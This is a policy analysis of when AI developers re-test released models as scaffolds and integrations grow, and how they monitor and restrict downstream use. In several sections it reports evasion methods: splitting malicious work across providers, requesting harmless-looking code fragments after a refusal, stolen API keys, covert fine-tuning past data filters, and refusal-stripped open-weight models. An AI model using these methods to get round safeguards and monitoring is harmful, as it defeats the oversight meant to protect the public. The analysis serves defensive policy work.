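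The narrower wording therefore probably makes little difference to OpenAI's duties in Europe. It could matter more in California, where the document is the framework itself. Stelling and colleagues note that a company there can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But OpenAI limits its rule on updating reports to models subject to the EU AI Act, so a Californian regulator would have little to enforce if OpenAI ignored a customer's integration.

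The Code and OpenAI also differ in what the developer has to know before it acts. Under the Code, a material change in how others integrate the model is in itself an example of a ground for reassessment. OpenAI's example requires that the integration "materially increase risk", which is what a reassessment is supposed to determine. In the older *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations as needed. Better evaluations help with the next model, but the promise does not oblige OpenAI to run them on models it has already released.

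Anthropic once required, in version 2.2 of its policy, a full round of testing when any model, new or existing, became "notably more capable" than the last one to go through such testing. A model could reach that level without further training once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic expressly counted better prompts and agent scaffolds among those methods. The company aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month.

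Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to test a model again when outside techniques had improved. The current policy has no such rule. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis between Risk Reports when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new scaffold for an old model does not meet either condition. The longest wait for a review is about seven months under both versions, so the main difference is what Anthropic must do. A Risk Report must present the evidence on each model's capabilities, but Anthropic does not promise to test every older model again with the latest tools.

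Meta says it will promptly update a preparedness report after "a change in circumstances" that materially alters its earlier risk assessment. Its two examples are a major incident and a move to a less restricted form of release, such as publishing the weights. The wording is broad enough to cover outside events such as the arrival of a powerful new scaffold, although Meta doesn't give that example.

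| Policy | Fixed dates | Developer's own changes | Outside events |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's Code | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Full assessment before the change reaches the market | Update if tools, integrations or declared conditions undermine the case for release |
| OpenAI | Decision every six months on whether to update | New assessment after a significant change in deployment conditions | General wording only; the example of integrations is limited to OpenAI's systems |
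| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months | Extra analysis for significantly more capable models | No separate trigger |
| Meta | No interval in its reporting rules for released models | New report if added tools or scaffolds materially increase capability | Update after a material change in circumstances |

### How twelve companies scored on later enhancements

Most companies promise less than these four. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One researcher did the initial scoring for most criteria and another did it for governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

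One criterion was how a company accounts for post-training enhancements when it assesses capability. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with 50% each. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less, meaning their frameworks barely mentioned the subject or left it out. The remaining three must have scored 25%, the only possible score between 10% and 50%.

The companies did better at describing tests before release than at deciding when to repeat them. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's full ability. Some companies also set clear intervals for testing. Anthropic scored 100% on that criterion, and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. But seven companies again scored 10% or less.

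These scores are now out of date for two companies. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the rule on accumulated enhancements, and Meta's framework as it stood before version 2 added mention of tools and scaffolds. They also scored written promises, and a company may retest more or less often than it promises. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The scores also depend more on whether a rule exists than on how good it is, so a badly chosen interval can still earn a high score.

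### A scaffold that appears a month after the review

This example shows how much the choice of trigger matters. A developer finishes a six-monthly review on 1 January and finds that its model is below the threshold. On 1 February, someone publishes a scaffold that would take the model over the threshold. A full evaluation takes 20 business days (28 calendar days if there are no holidays), which the Code describes as suitable for most risks.

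Under the calendar rule, the next report is due on 1 July, so the developer starts testing on 3 June. It includes the new scaffold in the tests and gets the result on the due date. By then people have had the scaffold for 150 days.

With an event trigger, the developer starts re-evaluating when it learns of the scaffold. If it learns on the first day, it has a result 28 days later, on 1 March. Each day it takes to notice delays the result by a day. If it takes 122 days, it starts on 3 June, no earlier than it would have on a calendar schedule.

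| What starts the evaluation | Testing starts | Result | Days in use before the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event, noticed at once | 1 February | 1 March | 28 |
| Event, noticed after 60 days | 2 April | 30 April | 88 |
| Calendar | 3 June | 1 July | 150 |
| Event nobody notices, for a model exempt from the calendar | Never | None | No limit |

The wait under a calendar schedule can be longer than in this example. If the scaffold appeared on 4 June, a day after the testers had finalized their tools, the July report would not cover it, and the next report would come on 1 January, 211 days after the scaffold appeared. If scaffolds appear at random times, the average wait is about 119 days, which is half of the six-month interval plus the 28 days of testing.

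Quarterly reviews would cut the average wait to about 74 days, but the developer would spend 80 of the roughly 250 business days in a year on full evaluations, instead of 40. Anthropic set a three-month interval in the first version of its policy and dropped it in 2024, after finding that it "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" and over improving their methods.

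A quick test can shorten the wait with less work. Suppose the developer in the example can run its automated tests with the new scaffold in three days. It would then know in the first week of February that the scores had jumped, and it could tighten safeguards while the full evaluation continued. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, when it paused some internal work after several days of tests, long before it reached a final rating. A quick test can still miss the danger, since the Code's standards for drawing out a model's full ability don't apply to light evaluations. A developer therefore has good reason to act on a high score but can take only limited reassurance from a low one.

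The Code also leaves some of the timing open. A developer must complete an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it, and the European Commission doesn't specify a number of days. The AI Office normally receives the update within five business days after the developer confirms it. There is no limit on how long the developer may take to become aware of the grounds.

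### The objection to fixed dates

Some in the industry want to rely on events alone. The fullest statement of this view is *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, written from the standpoint of companies that provide models. The draft it responded to would have had developers report every six months on whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they had followed them. The paper argued that such reports "are not risk-based" and would take safety engineers away from their work to produce redundant documents. It asked instead for updates to Model Reports after "major shifts in a model's risk profile".

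The objection is partly justified, because a fixed schedule requires re-evaluation even when nothing has changed, and Anthropic's experience with quarterly testing suggests that the burden on safety teams is real. The final Code is also closer to what the paper proposed. Developers assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt them, and the six-monthly duty applies only to Model Reports for the most capable models. The exception for unchanged models removes much of the redundant work.

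However, an event trigger works only if the developer notices the event, and the same paper asked the Commission to limit the monitoring that would help developers do so. It objected to provisions that extend post-release monitoring into other companies' products, partly on privacy grounds, and argued that developers need only receive and investigate reports from the companies that build and run those products. But a company that has built a useful laboratory assistant has little reason to report that the assistant might also help a beginner make a weapon, and it has probably never tested for this. A developer relying on such reports could easily take longer than the 122 days in the example to find out.

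Privacy and customer contracts are fair reasons to limit monitoring. But a developer that sees less of what others build has more need to retest on a schedule, because it may miss developments that would otherwise prompt a retest.

Retesting on fixed dates also catches gradual change. Suppose that three new scaffolds appear over six months, and each repairs a tenth of the errors that remain. None looks like a major shift in the model's risk profile, but together they repair 27% of the errors, which is more than the 25% that the alarm at 45% allowed for. A developer that waits for one large change would not retest, even though the margin is gone.

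Outsiders can also check a date more easily. Anyone can see whether a company published its report on time, but whether it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that something had changed depends on what its staff knew and how they judged it. Stelling and colleagues make a related criticism of company frameworks in general, that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify.

The best answer to the complaint about wasted effort is to keep the schedule but make the scheduled test less work. On the first day of each month, a developer could search for the strongest public scaffolds and run its automated tests with them on every model still in use. It would run the full 20-day evaluation only if the scores changed or one of its declared conditions occurred. In the example, a search on 1 March would have found the February scaffold even if nobody at the developer had heard of it. But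 if a company connected the model to its own laboratory equipment and kept the software private, the search would miss it, and the developer would have to learn of it some other way.

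## Monitoring how released models are combined

Ecosystem monitoring means gathering evidence across many users and products about what people build with released models. The main argument for it is the existence of private combinations, such as a biotechnology company's own laboratory software built around a model, because someone has to watch for dangerous combinations if nobody can list them in advance.

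If a customer can attach any combination of twenty tools to a model, there are 2^20 possible sets, or about a million, which is far too many to evaluate fully. Combining models with one another adds many more possibilities. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing them, and those models alone form about 1.7 trillion pairs.

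Picking out the few of these combinations that matter can take knowledge that release testers don't have, such as how a particular laboratory instrument behaves. Testers may therefore miss some of them even if, as a defender of release testing can argue, almost all the others are useless and need no testing. Monitoring relies on users instead. Many people try additions, keep the ones that work and publish some of them, so a monitor can start from a short list of combinations that have already proved useful. However, the monitor learns of a combination only after someone has built it.

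### What to watch and who can watch it

Usage records (the requests people send and the tools the model calls) show what people are attempting, but often not whether they succeeded. New tools and scaffolds in public repositories show what anyone with moderate skill could now build. Modified copies of open-weight models show which safeguards people have removed. Test scores for a model with its additions measure what it can do, whether or not anyone has misused it. Incident reports are the best evidence of actual harm, but they are available only after it has occurred.

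A developer usually needs more than one of these methods. A developer that finds a new scaffold online still has to test whether the scaffold lifts the model over a capability threshold. If scores jump on a public test, the developer still has to find out who is using the scaffold behind the jump and for what.

No organisation can watch everything. Developers and cloud companies see usage only on their own services. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can test models and receive confidential information. Independent researchers can study whatever is public. The company that builds a product knows the most about it.

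### What the European Code asks developers to do

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's Code requires signatories to carry out "appropriate" monitoring after release, so that they notice when a risk they accepted has become unacceptable. The measure gives eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account but don't have to use.

Five of the methods depend on other people volunteering information: user feedback, reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding flaws, and regular talks with affected groups. Another three use information the developer already holds: privacy-preserving logs, records of customers who broke its rules, and features outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning.

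The other three methods use information from outside the developer and are the most useful for tracking how models are combined. A developer can search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use. It can also support outside research on the model and set up public leaderboards where people post test scores. If an old model's score suddenly rises on a leaderboard that accepts scaffolds, someone has probably found a better scaffold. But few people would post a score for weapon-making, so the developer would have to infer the danger from scores on harmless tasks such as programming.

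Signatories also have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator could connect either version to tools that the developer never tried. The developer may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. It also may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing, provided they follow rules on security and responsible disclosure, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms protect evaluators who find something embarrassing, but the developer still writes the criteria for choosing evaluators.

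The Code requires much less monitoring of models in other companies' products. A signatory that provides or deploys an AI system containing its own model has to monitor the model as part of that system, so OpenAI would have to monitor its model inside Codex. The measure doesn't require OpenAI to monitor the same model inside a customer's laboratory assistant, though it might learn about the assistant through one of the eleven methods.

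Measure 9.1 partly fills this gap with reports from the companies themselves. Signatories must tell downstream firms, users and others which channels exist for reporting serious incidents to the developer or the AI Office. But if a firm discovers that its product can do something dangerous and no one has been hurt, it has no serious incident to report. Developers can write broader reporting duties into their contracts with downstream firms.

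Under Measure 9.1, developers also review police and media reports, research papers and databases of reported AI failures and misuse. A database built from press coverage may not record which models and tools the people involved had combined. The developer's report to the AI Office should be more useful, because it has to cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and any related near misses. When an incident involves models from two signatories, the AI Office may be the only body that receives both reports and can put them together.

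The deadlines for a first report run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, but if an attacker used three models, one of the developers may never learn of it.

### What each watcher can see

| Watcher | Developer's interface | Partner's cloud platform | Downloadable weights |
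|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests and responses, but not the customer's surrounding software | Whatever the contract provides | Public copies and public code only |
| Cloud host | Nothing, unless the customer's own software also runs there | Requests and responses, within its privacy terms | That a customer is renting computers, but seldom what runs on them |
| Government institute | Its own test results, and reports that others send | Its own test results, and reports that others send | Its own tests of any public copy with any tools, but not private use |
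| Independent researchers | Public code, and tests that the developer's rules allow | Public code, and tests that the host's rules allow | Public copies and their origins, and tests with any tools |
| Company that built the product | The whole product | The whole product | The whole product, unless its customers run it themselves |

Even on its own service, a developer sees only part of how its model is combined with other tools. A request to interpret a gene sequence can look the same whether it comes from a student or from a program that controls a laboratory robot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who made openly malicious requests. When the model refused them, this person asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI could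 not verify what happened to the pieces.

Stricter checks on ambiguous requests would produce many false alarms. Suppose a service handles ten million sessions a day, ten of which are dangerous. An automated check catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every 10,000 harmless sessions. Staff would then receive 1,009 alerts a day, only nine of them real, and would often not know enough about the surrounding system to identify those nine.

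Splitting the work across providers hides it further. If each provider investigates any customer who takes five suspicious steps, someone who needs nine steps can take three with each of three providers without setting off an alert. People already divide their work this way, though often for convenience. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that in OpenAI's cases, the operators typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plan. One group asked ChatGPT how to use the Chinese model DeepSeek to automate phishing, the sending of deceptive emails. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the group went ahead or which model it used.

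A developer may also be wrong about who is using its model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a trade in stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a model. An attacker with a stolen key appears in the developer's records as the legitimate customer, who is billed for the attacker's use.

Some business customers' contracts require the provider to delete their requests after processing them. Automated checks can still examine each request as it arrives. But if investigators learn in June that a certain scaffold is dangerous, they can't search those customers' requests from May to see who was using it.

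None of these records exist for a model that people run on their own machines. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that users can switch off any separate monitoring software supplied with the weights. A developer that plans to publish weights can first offer the model through its own interface, see what people build, and adjust its safeguards or release plans before publishing them.

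### What developers' investigators have found

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that composition matters in real misuse. The study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 and matched the activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The median account used 16 techniques. The actor behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score but used only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many.

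This actor stood out because of its scaffold, which connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security-testing tools so that the model could carry out the stages of an attack itself and decide what to do next. The catalogue had no entry for this kind of automation, so a monitor that classified requests one by one would have underrated the most dangerous actor in the data.

The same study reports that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts for which they had enough detail, and 80% of the actors had used Claude Code. The data are therefore more informative about combinations inside Anthropic's own product, where the company can observe activity well, than about software that customers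 wrote and ran elsewhere.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Less than a year earlier, that method had stood out in the data. Now publicly available attack software reproduced much of the original scaffold, and several of the operations used that software or versions of it. This is a good reason to search public repositories, because a developer could have found and tested the software without reading any customer's requests.

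Investigators often discover misuse late. In the spring of 2026, one person using only stolen keys attacked European political organisations for a month and got into at least 14 of the 42 that Anthropic identified as targets. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks.

Anthropic also stopped an advertising company that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic considers this an early disruption because few real readers had found the sites. But the company had registered the sites in mid-2025, months before the period covered by Anthropic's report began in December.

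Anthropic can see an influence operation while people are using Claude to prepare it, but not once the material is public. It then depends on open sources, data from other companies and outside investigators. A tip from one group of investigators led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from partners and open sources as well as its own detection tools and enforcement staff.

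OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later had it edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports also described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves. If the user had edited the reports with one of those models, OpenAI would have seen only the refused request.

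Companies can sometimes link an actor's activity across different developers' models by publishing what they find. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI recognized from Anthropic's report that the same actor was behind an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. This is a slow way to share leads, however, because a developer may describe a case months after closing the accounts.

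Google can compare activity on its model with attacks on victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both activity in Gemini and cases in which Google's Mandiant unit helped organisations respond to attacks. Google also reports finding an attacker with a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have found it in time to prevent that.

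These investigations show that developers can catch people who combine models with ordinary tools. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would notice when additions push a model over a capability threshold. In its October 2025 report, for example, OpenAI found no sign that its models had given the cyber attackers new offensive abilities. The published cases also leave out undetected operations, so they can't show what share of operations monitoring catches.

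### Tracing copies of open-weight models

Researchers can track publicly shared open-weight models without help from any developer. Many pages on Hugging Face name the model the uploader started from, so researchers can draw family trees of models and their modified descendants, some of which run to many generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that people had modified in at least two successive rounds.

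10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the most detailed tracing of risky copies. The researchers found 3,471 models with deliberately removed refusals on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies suited to ordinary computers. Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. Other people had copied each original an average of 2.4 times, so deleting the original did little to make the model unavailable.

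The applications people built next are more relevant to composition. The researchers identified 1,643 applications on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, that used or recommended these models, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

That rise in applications began before the number of modified models increased sharply, so a monitor that only counted new models would have missed its start. The rise coincided with a service that made the models easier to install. 10a Labs concludes that the applications are better evidence of how people use the models than the models' own pages are.

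The study came out in September 2026, about six months after its newest data. New modified models averaged about 89 a month until software automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterward. Anyone counting uploads every month would have seen the jump by the end of 2025, well before the study came out.

The counts are approximate. An AI model sorted the search results, and the researchers did not check its accuracy against human judgements. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, and the study did not cover private repositories or the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee. The researchers also did not test what the applications could do, so a developer can use the figures to decide where to look, but not to determine whether any combination has crossed a threshold.

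Tracing also becomes harder when uploaders don't say where a model came from. Researchers can sometimes identify a model's parent by comparing the two models' parameters. But Casper and colleagues calculate that tracing every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive every day. Most methods also work only when a model has a single parent, so they can't trace one made by merging several.

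Watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model, might help track how released models are combined, but current ones can disappear after common changes such as compression, fine-tuning or merging. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of tracing methods, although developers may use them without reporting it.

### Measuring capability after release

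Someone still has to test the combinations found through monitoring. Government institutes are well placed to do this because they can work with classified information about weapons and don't sell the models they test. The UK institute ran short of time when it tested Astra before release. After release, it would have no launch deadline and could include tools that did not exist at launch.

Most published tracking compares individual models rather than combinations of them, but it still helps in judging how long monitoring through a developer's service will keep working. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

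If the gap Epoch AI measured holds for the abilities that put Astra at the Critical level in September 2026, people could be running a comparable open-weight model on their own machines by about March or April 2027. They could then combine it with anything they liked, and no developer would see their requests. The estimate is rough, because a gap measured across many tests may not hold for the hardest attacks, but it indicates when developers and governments will need sources of information other than usage records.

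A tracker could study composition more directly by keeping the model fixed and changing what surrounds it. Each quarter, an institute could run the same older model with the best scaffold available and publish the change in its score. That would show how quickly additions were using up developers' safety margins, which would help every developer decide when to re-evaluate.

### Cost, surveillance and trade secrets

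The cost of monitoring depends heavily on what the monitor looks at. Eight people wrote the 10a Labs study from public data, using an AI model to sort more than 60,000 search results. Investigating accounts costs far more, because staff have to work out what each user was trying to do. This favours starting with public software and public copies, and investigating accounts only when there is a specific reason.

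The objection about surveillance is more serious. To find the rare customer who is building something dangerous, a developer has to examine everyone else's requests, including those of doctors, lawyers and journalists. A careful attacker can avoid this scrutiny by running an open-weight model, as the operators in OpenAI's Chinese case did. As open-weight models become stronger, the loss of privacy falls increasingly on people who pose no threat.

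Part of the answer is to keep less information. The Code's methods include privacy-preserving logging, which could, for example, record that a session used a gene-sequence database and an ordering service without storing what the user wrote. A provider could also publish only totals, such as the number of customers who connected a model to laboratory equipment each month. Researchers and governments could use sharp rises in these totals to decide which combinations to test.

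Totals are useful for spotting trends but not rare events. If 40,000 customers use biological software and twelve of them have found a dangerous way to combine it with a model, the monthly total will hardly change. Publishers of statistics also often leave out very small groups to protect privacy, and a dangerous new combination is likely to start in such a group. Aggregate reporting can therefore replace much of the routine inspection of customers, but not the investigation of specific leads.

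Commercial secrecy also weakens the industry proposal to rely on reports from companies that build on released models. A start-up that builds a coding product on OpenAI's model competes with Codex, so it has good reason not to tell OpenAI how its scaffold works. Reporting to a public body would remove part of this conflict. Measure 9.1 already lets firms report incidents to the AI Office instead of the developer, and the office could accept reports of dangerous new capabilities on the same basis. It could then warn the developer that a certain type of tool had greatly increased its model's abilities, without naming the firm or describing the product.

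That arrangement would still depend on the firm testing its own product and choosing to report the result. If a biotechnology company combines a model with private laboratory software, usage records show only fragments of the combination, repository searches show nothing, and an incident report would come too late. Only the company can see the whole combination, so developers would have to require it by contract, or governments by law, to look for dangerous capabilities and report them.

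## Placing conditions on integration partners

The main argument for placing duties on integration partners is that whoever combines a model with other tools knows the combination best and can change it most easily. For example, a company that connects a model to its own laboratory software has only that combination to test, and it knows its own instruments and customers. It can also fix a problem with a targeted change, such as removing one function or reserving it for trained staff.

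In the gap formula, such duties restrict A(i, t), the additions a given actor can obtain, without changing the model. Suppose a biotechnology company finds that its assistant would enable a beginner to complete difficult laboratory work, so it sells the assistant only to established laboratories. The assistant still exists, but the beginner can't easily get it.

A good test also requires knowledge of the threat and the underlying model. A start-up's engineers may not know at which step attackers usually get stuck. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, write that such firms often know little about how the underlying model was built and have limited access to it, so they may weaken its safeguards without noticing. The model's developer understands the threat and the model but not the product, so any workable set of duties has to combine what both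 companies know.

### What a developer can require

Developers already place conditions on everyone who builds on their hosted models. The most basic condition is a usage policy that lists forbidden purposes. OpenAI's contract, in a copy published by a reseller, also makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through the customer's own application. A start-up is therefore responsible to OpenAI if a user plans an attack with its product. This gives the start-up a reason to monitor users, but doesn't require it to find out beforehand what the product could help them do.

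Developers can also limit fine-tuning by capping its amount, inspecting the training examples, or refusing data about chemical and biological weapons. These controls are imperfect even on the developer's own computers. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface until it acted on harmful instructions, getting past the inspection of training data and the filters on requests and answers. Other researchers accidentally weakened models' safeguards using ordinary, harmless training data.

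Limits on tools are harder to enforce, because a contract can forbid a connection that the developer would never detect.

| Condition | What it restricts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Harmful purposes | A dangerous product that nobody has misused yet |
| Identity check | Anonymous users and people already banned | Stolen accounts, and honest customers who build something dangerous |
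| Vetted access | Who can use the least restricted models | What an approved customer connects to the model |
| Fine-tuning limits | Changes to the model's parameters | Tools, scaffolds and retrieval |
| Duty to test and report | The release of unexamined products | Dangers that the firm lacks the skill or motive to find |
| Cloud reseller's terms | Customers who buy through another company | Anything the contract doesn't let the developer check |
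| Open-weight licence | Use by people who respect the licence | Everyone else |
| Suspension | Further use of a hosted model | The rest of the product, which the firm can attach to another model |

Only the duty to test and report deals directly with composed capability. The other conditions mostly concern the customer's identity and intentions, so they work best against people with bad intentions. A well-intentioned company can satisfy them all and still build a combination that takes the model over a threshold.

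### OpenAI's vetted access for cybersecurity

OpenAI runs the best-documented programme of this kind. It began as Trusted Access for Cyber. SecurityBrief US reported that the programme was growing from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. In June 2026, OpenAI added a scheme for security vendors that want to build its tools into their own products and services, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme*.

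The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two levels of access since August, when OpenAI published *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* lists finding flaws, reviewing code and analysing malware among the permitted tasks. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, which customers can use to check whether an attack on a flaw works. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

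Admission matters a great deal because Astra completed most trial attacks under Daybreak Blue and almost none with its standard safeguards. Applicants must identify their organisation, describe their professional use of the model and answer further questions before and after admission. The form OpenAI used in August also involved a government ID check. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

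OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, as it stood in August 2026, sets out customers' obligations after admission. A customer may give access only to its own staff, only if they need it, and only for approved defensive work. It may not sell or share the capabilities with others without OpenAI's written consent. It must tell OpenAI if the information on its application changes, and immediately if it suspects unauthorised use. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, ask for more documents or add new conditions, all at its sole discretion.

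The written consent requirement is the most useful of these terms for composition. A security company can't lawfully turn its special access into a product until OpenAI agrees, so OpenAI has a natural opportunity to ask what the product will contain. OpenAI does give this consent, and Axios names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies allowed to put the models into security products and managed services.

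However, the addendum doesn't require customers to test the finished product for dangerous capabilities, and it doesn't restrict which tools they connect. Suppose an approved vendor connects the model to its private database of software flaws and discovers that the product can now break into well-protected systems without human help. Nobody has gained unauthorised access, and the vendor's purpose is still defensive. Unless the discovery changes something on the application form, the addendum gives the vendor no clear duty to report it. OpenAI has already reserved the right to add requirements, so it could fix this by requiring customers to test the finished product and report the result as a condition of its consent.

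Government customers face a stricter rule under separate terms. They and their contractors may not resell the access, embed it in a product or pass it to other users. This prevents most composition for outside customers, but it also prevents useful products. A contractor can still combine the model with other tools for its approved government work.

The addendum also makes customers pay for third-party claims that arise when someone uses their credentials in violation of its terms, and it removes the usual limits on their liability. This gives a large company a strong reason to protect its access. The effect on a small one is weaker, because a start-up with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, while the harms that threshold policies address can reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The clause doesn't cover harm from permitted use of a combination nobody knew was dangerous.

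### Buying the same access through a cloud platform

Daybreak customers can also reach both levels through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services sells access to other companies' models. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) presents this as a way for security staff to use the models in their existing Amazon environments.

A Bedrock customer signs a platform-specific version of OpenAI's services agreement, which Amazon publishes with its terms for third-party models. The addendum still applies, so the customer must also complete OpenAI's form and get OpenAI's approval. Without this requirement, anyone OpenAI had turned down could buy the same model from a reseller.

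Amazon is well placed to add conditions because a customer on its platform may run the model, the database and the surrounding software in one place. It could ask customers to declare when they connect a vetted model to certain kinds of tools, which would not require reading what they write. The model's developer would then know which products to ask about.

### Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic has gone further by withholding whole models from general sale. In April 2026 it gave members of Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The project's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-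 or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations.

New partners in the Claude Mythos preview must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get the model. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the new group covers more than 15 countries and includes power, water and telecommunications companies and healthcare providers. The security requirements mainly guard against theft and careless handling. They are less useful for predicting what a partner will build, although the risk is smaller when a partner scans its own code than when it sells a product to strangers.

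Anthropic has also kept later versions restricted, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, reports that Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and the publicly available Fable 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. If so, vetting controls access to abilities that the public model also has but refuses to use, and a customer who got around those refusals would not need approval.

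Governments have also decided which organisations can be partners. In mid-2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers, and two weeks later allowed it to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations at the government's request. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and objected to it becoming the norm.

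With so few partners, a developer can scrutinise each one closely. If it spent 20 business days evaluating each partner's product, one hundred partners would need 2,000 days of testing a year, which eight teams could do. Doing the same for the thousands of users in OpenAI's programme would take hundreds of teams. A developer that wants to examine combinations individually therefore has to keep its list of partners short, which would leave many capable defenders without the model.

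Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. This review could partly serve to vet integration partners and set conditions on them, since partners have a strong incentive to answer questions before they get a contract. Its usefulness for managing the risks of combining the model with other tools depends on whether the officer asks what the partner will connect to the model, and whether a contract with a small start-up that has a dangerous product would count as major.

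### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

The EU AI Act uses the term "downstream provider" for a company that builds a general-purpose model into an AI system. This company takes on the duties that concern the system, while the company that provides the model keeps those that concern the model, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

This division leaves a gap for dangerous combinations. The Act's heaviest duties on systems apply to uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. An assistant for laboratory research or security testing would normally fall outside that list. The model's developer must give downstream firms documentation and help them comply, but the Act places no general duty on those firms to tell the developer what they have built.

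A firm takes on a model provider's duties if it changes a model enough to count as the provider of a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission describes this as a high threshold that applies in exceptional circumstances.

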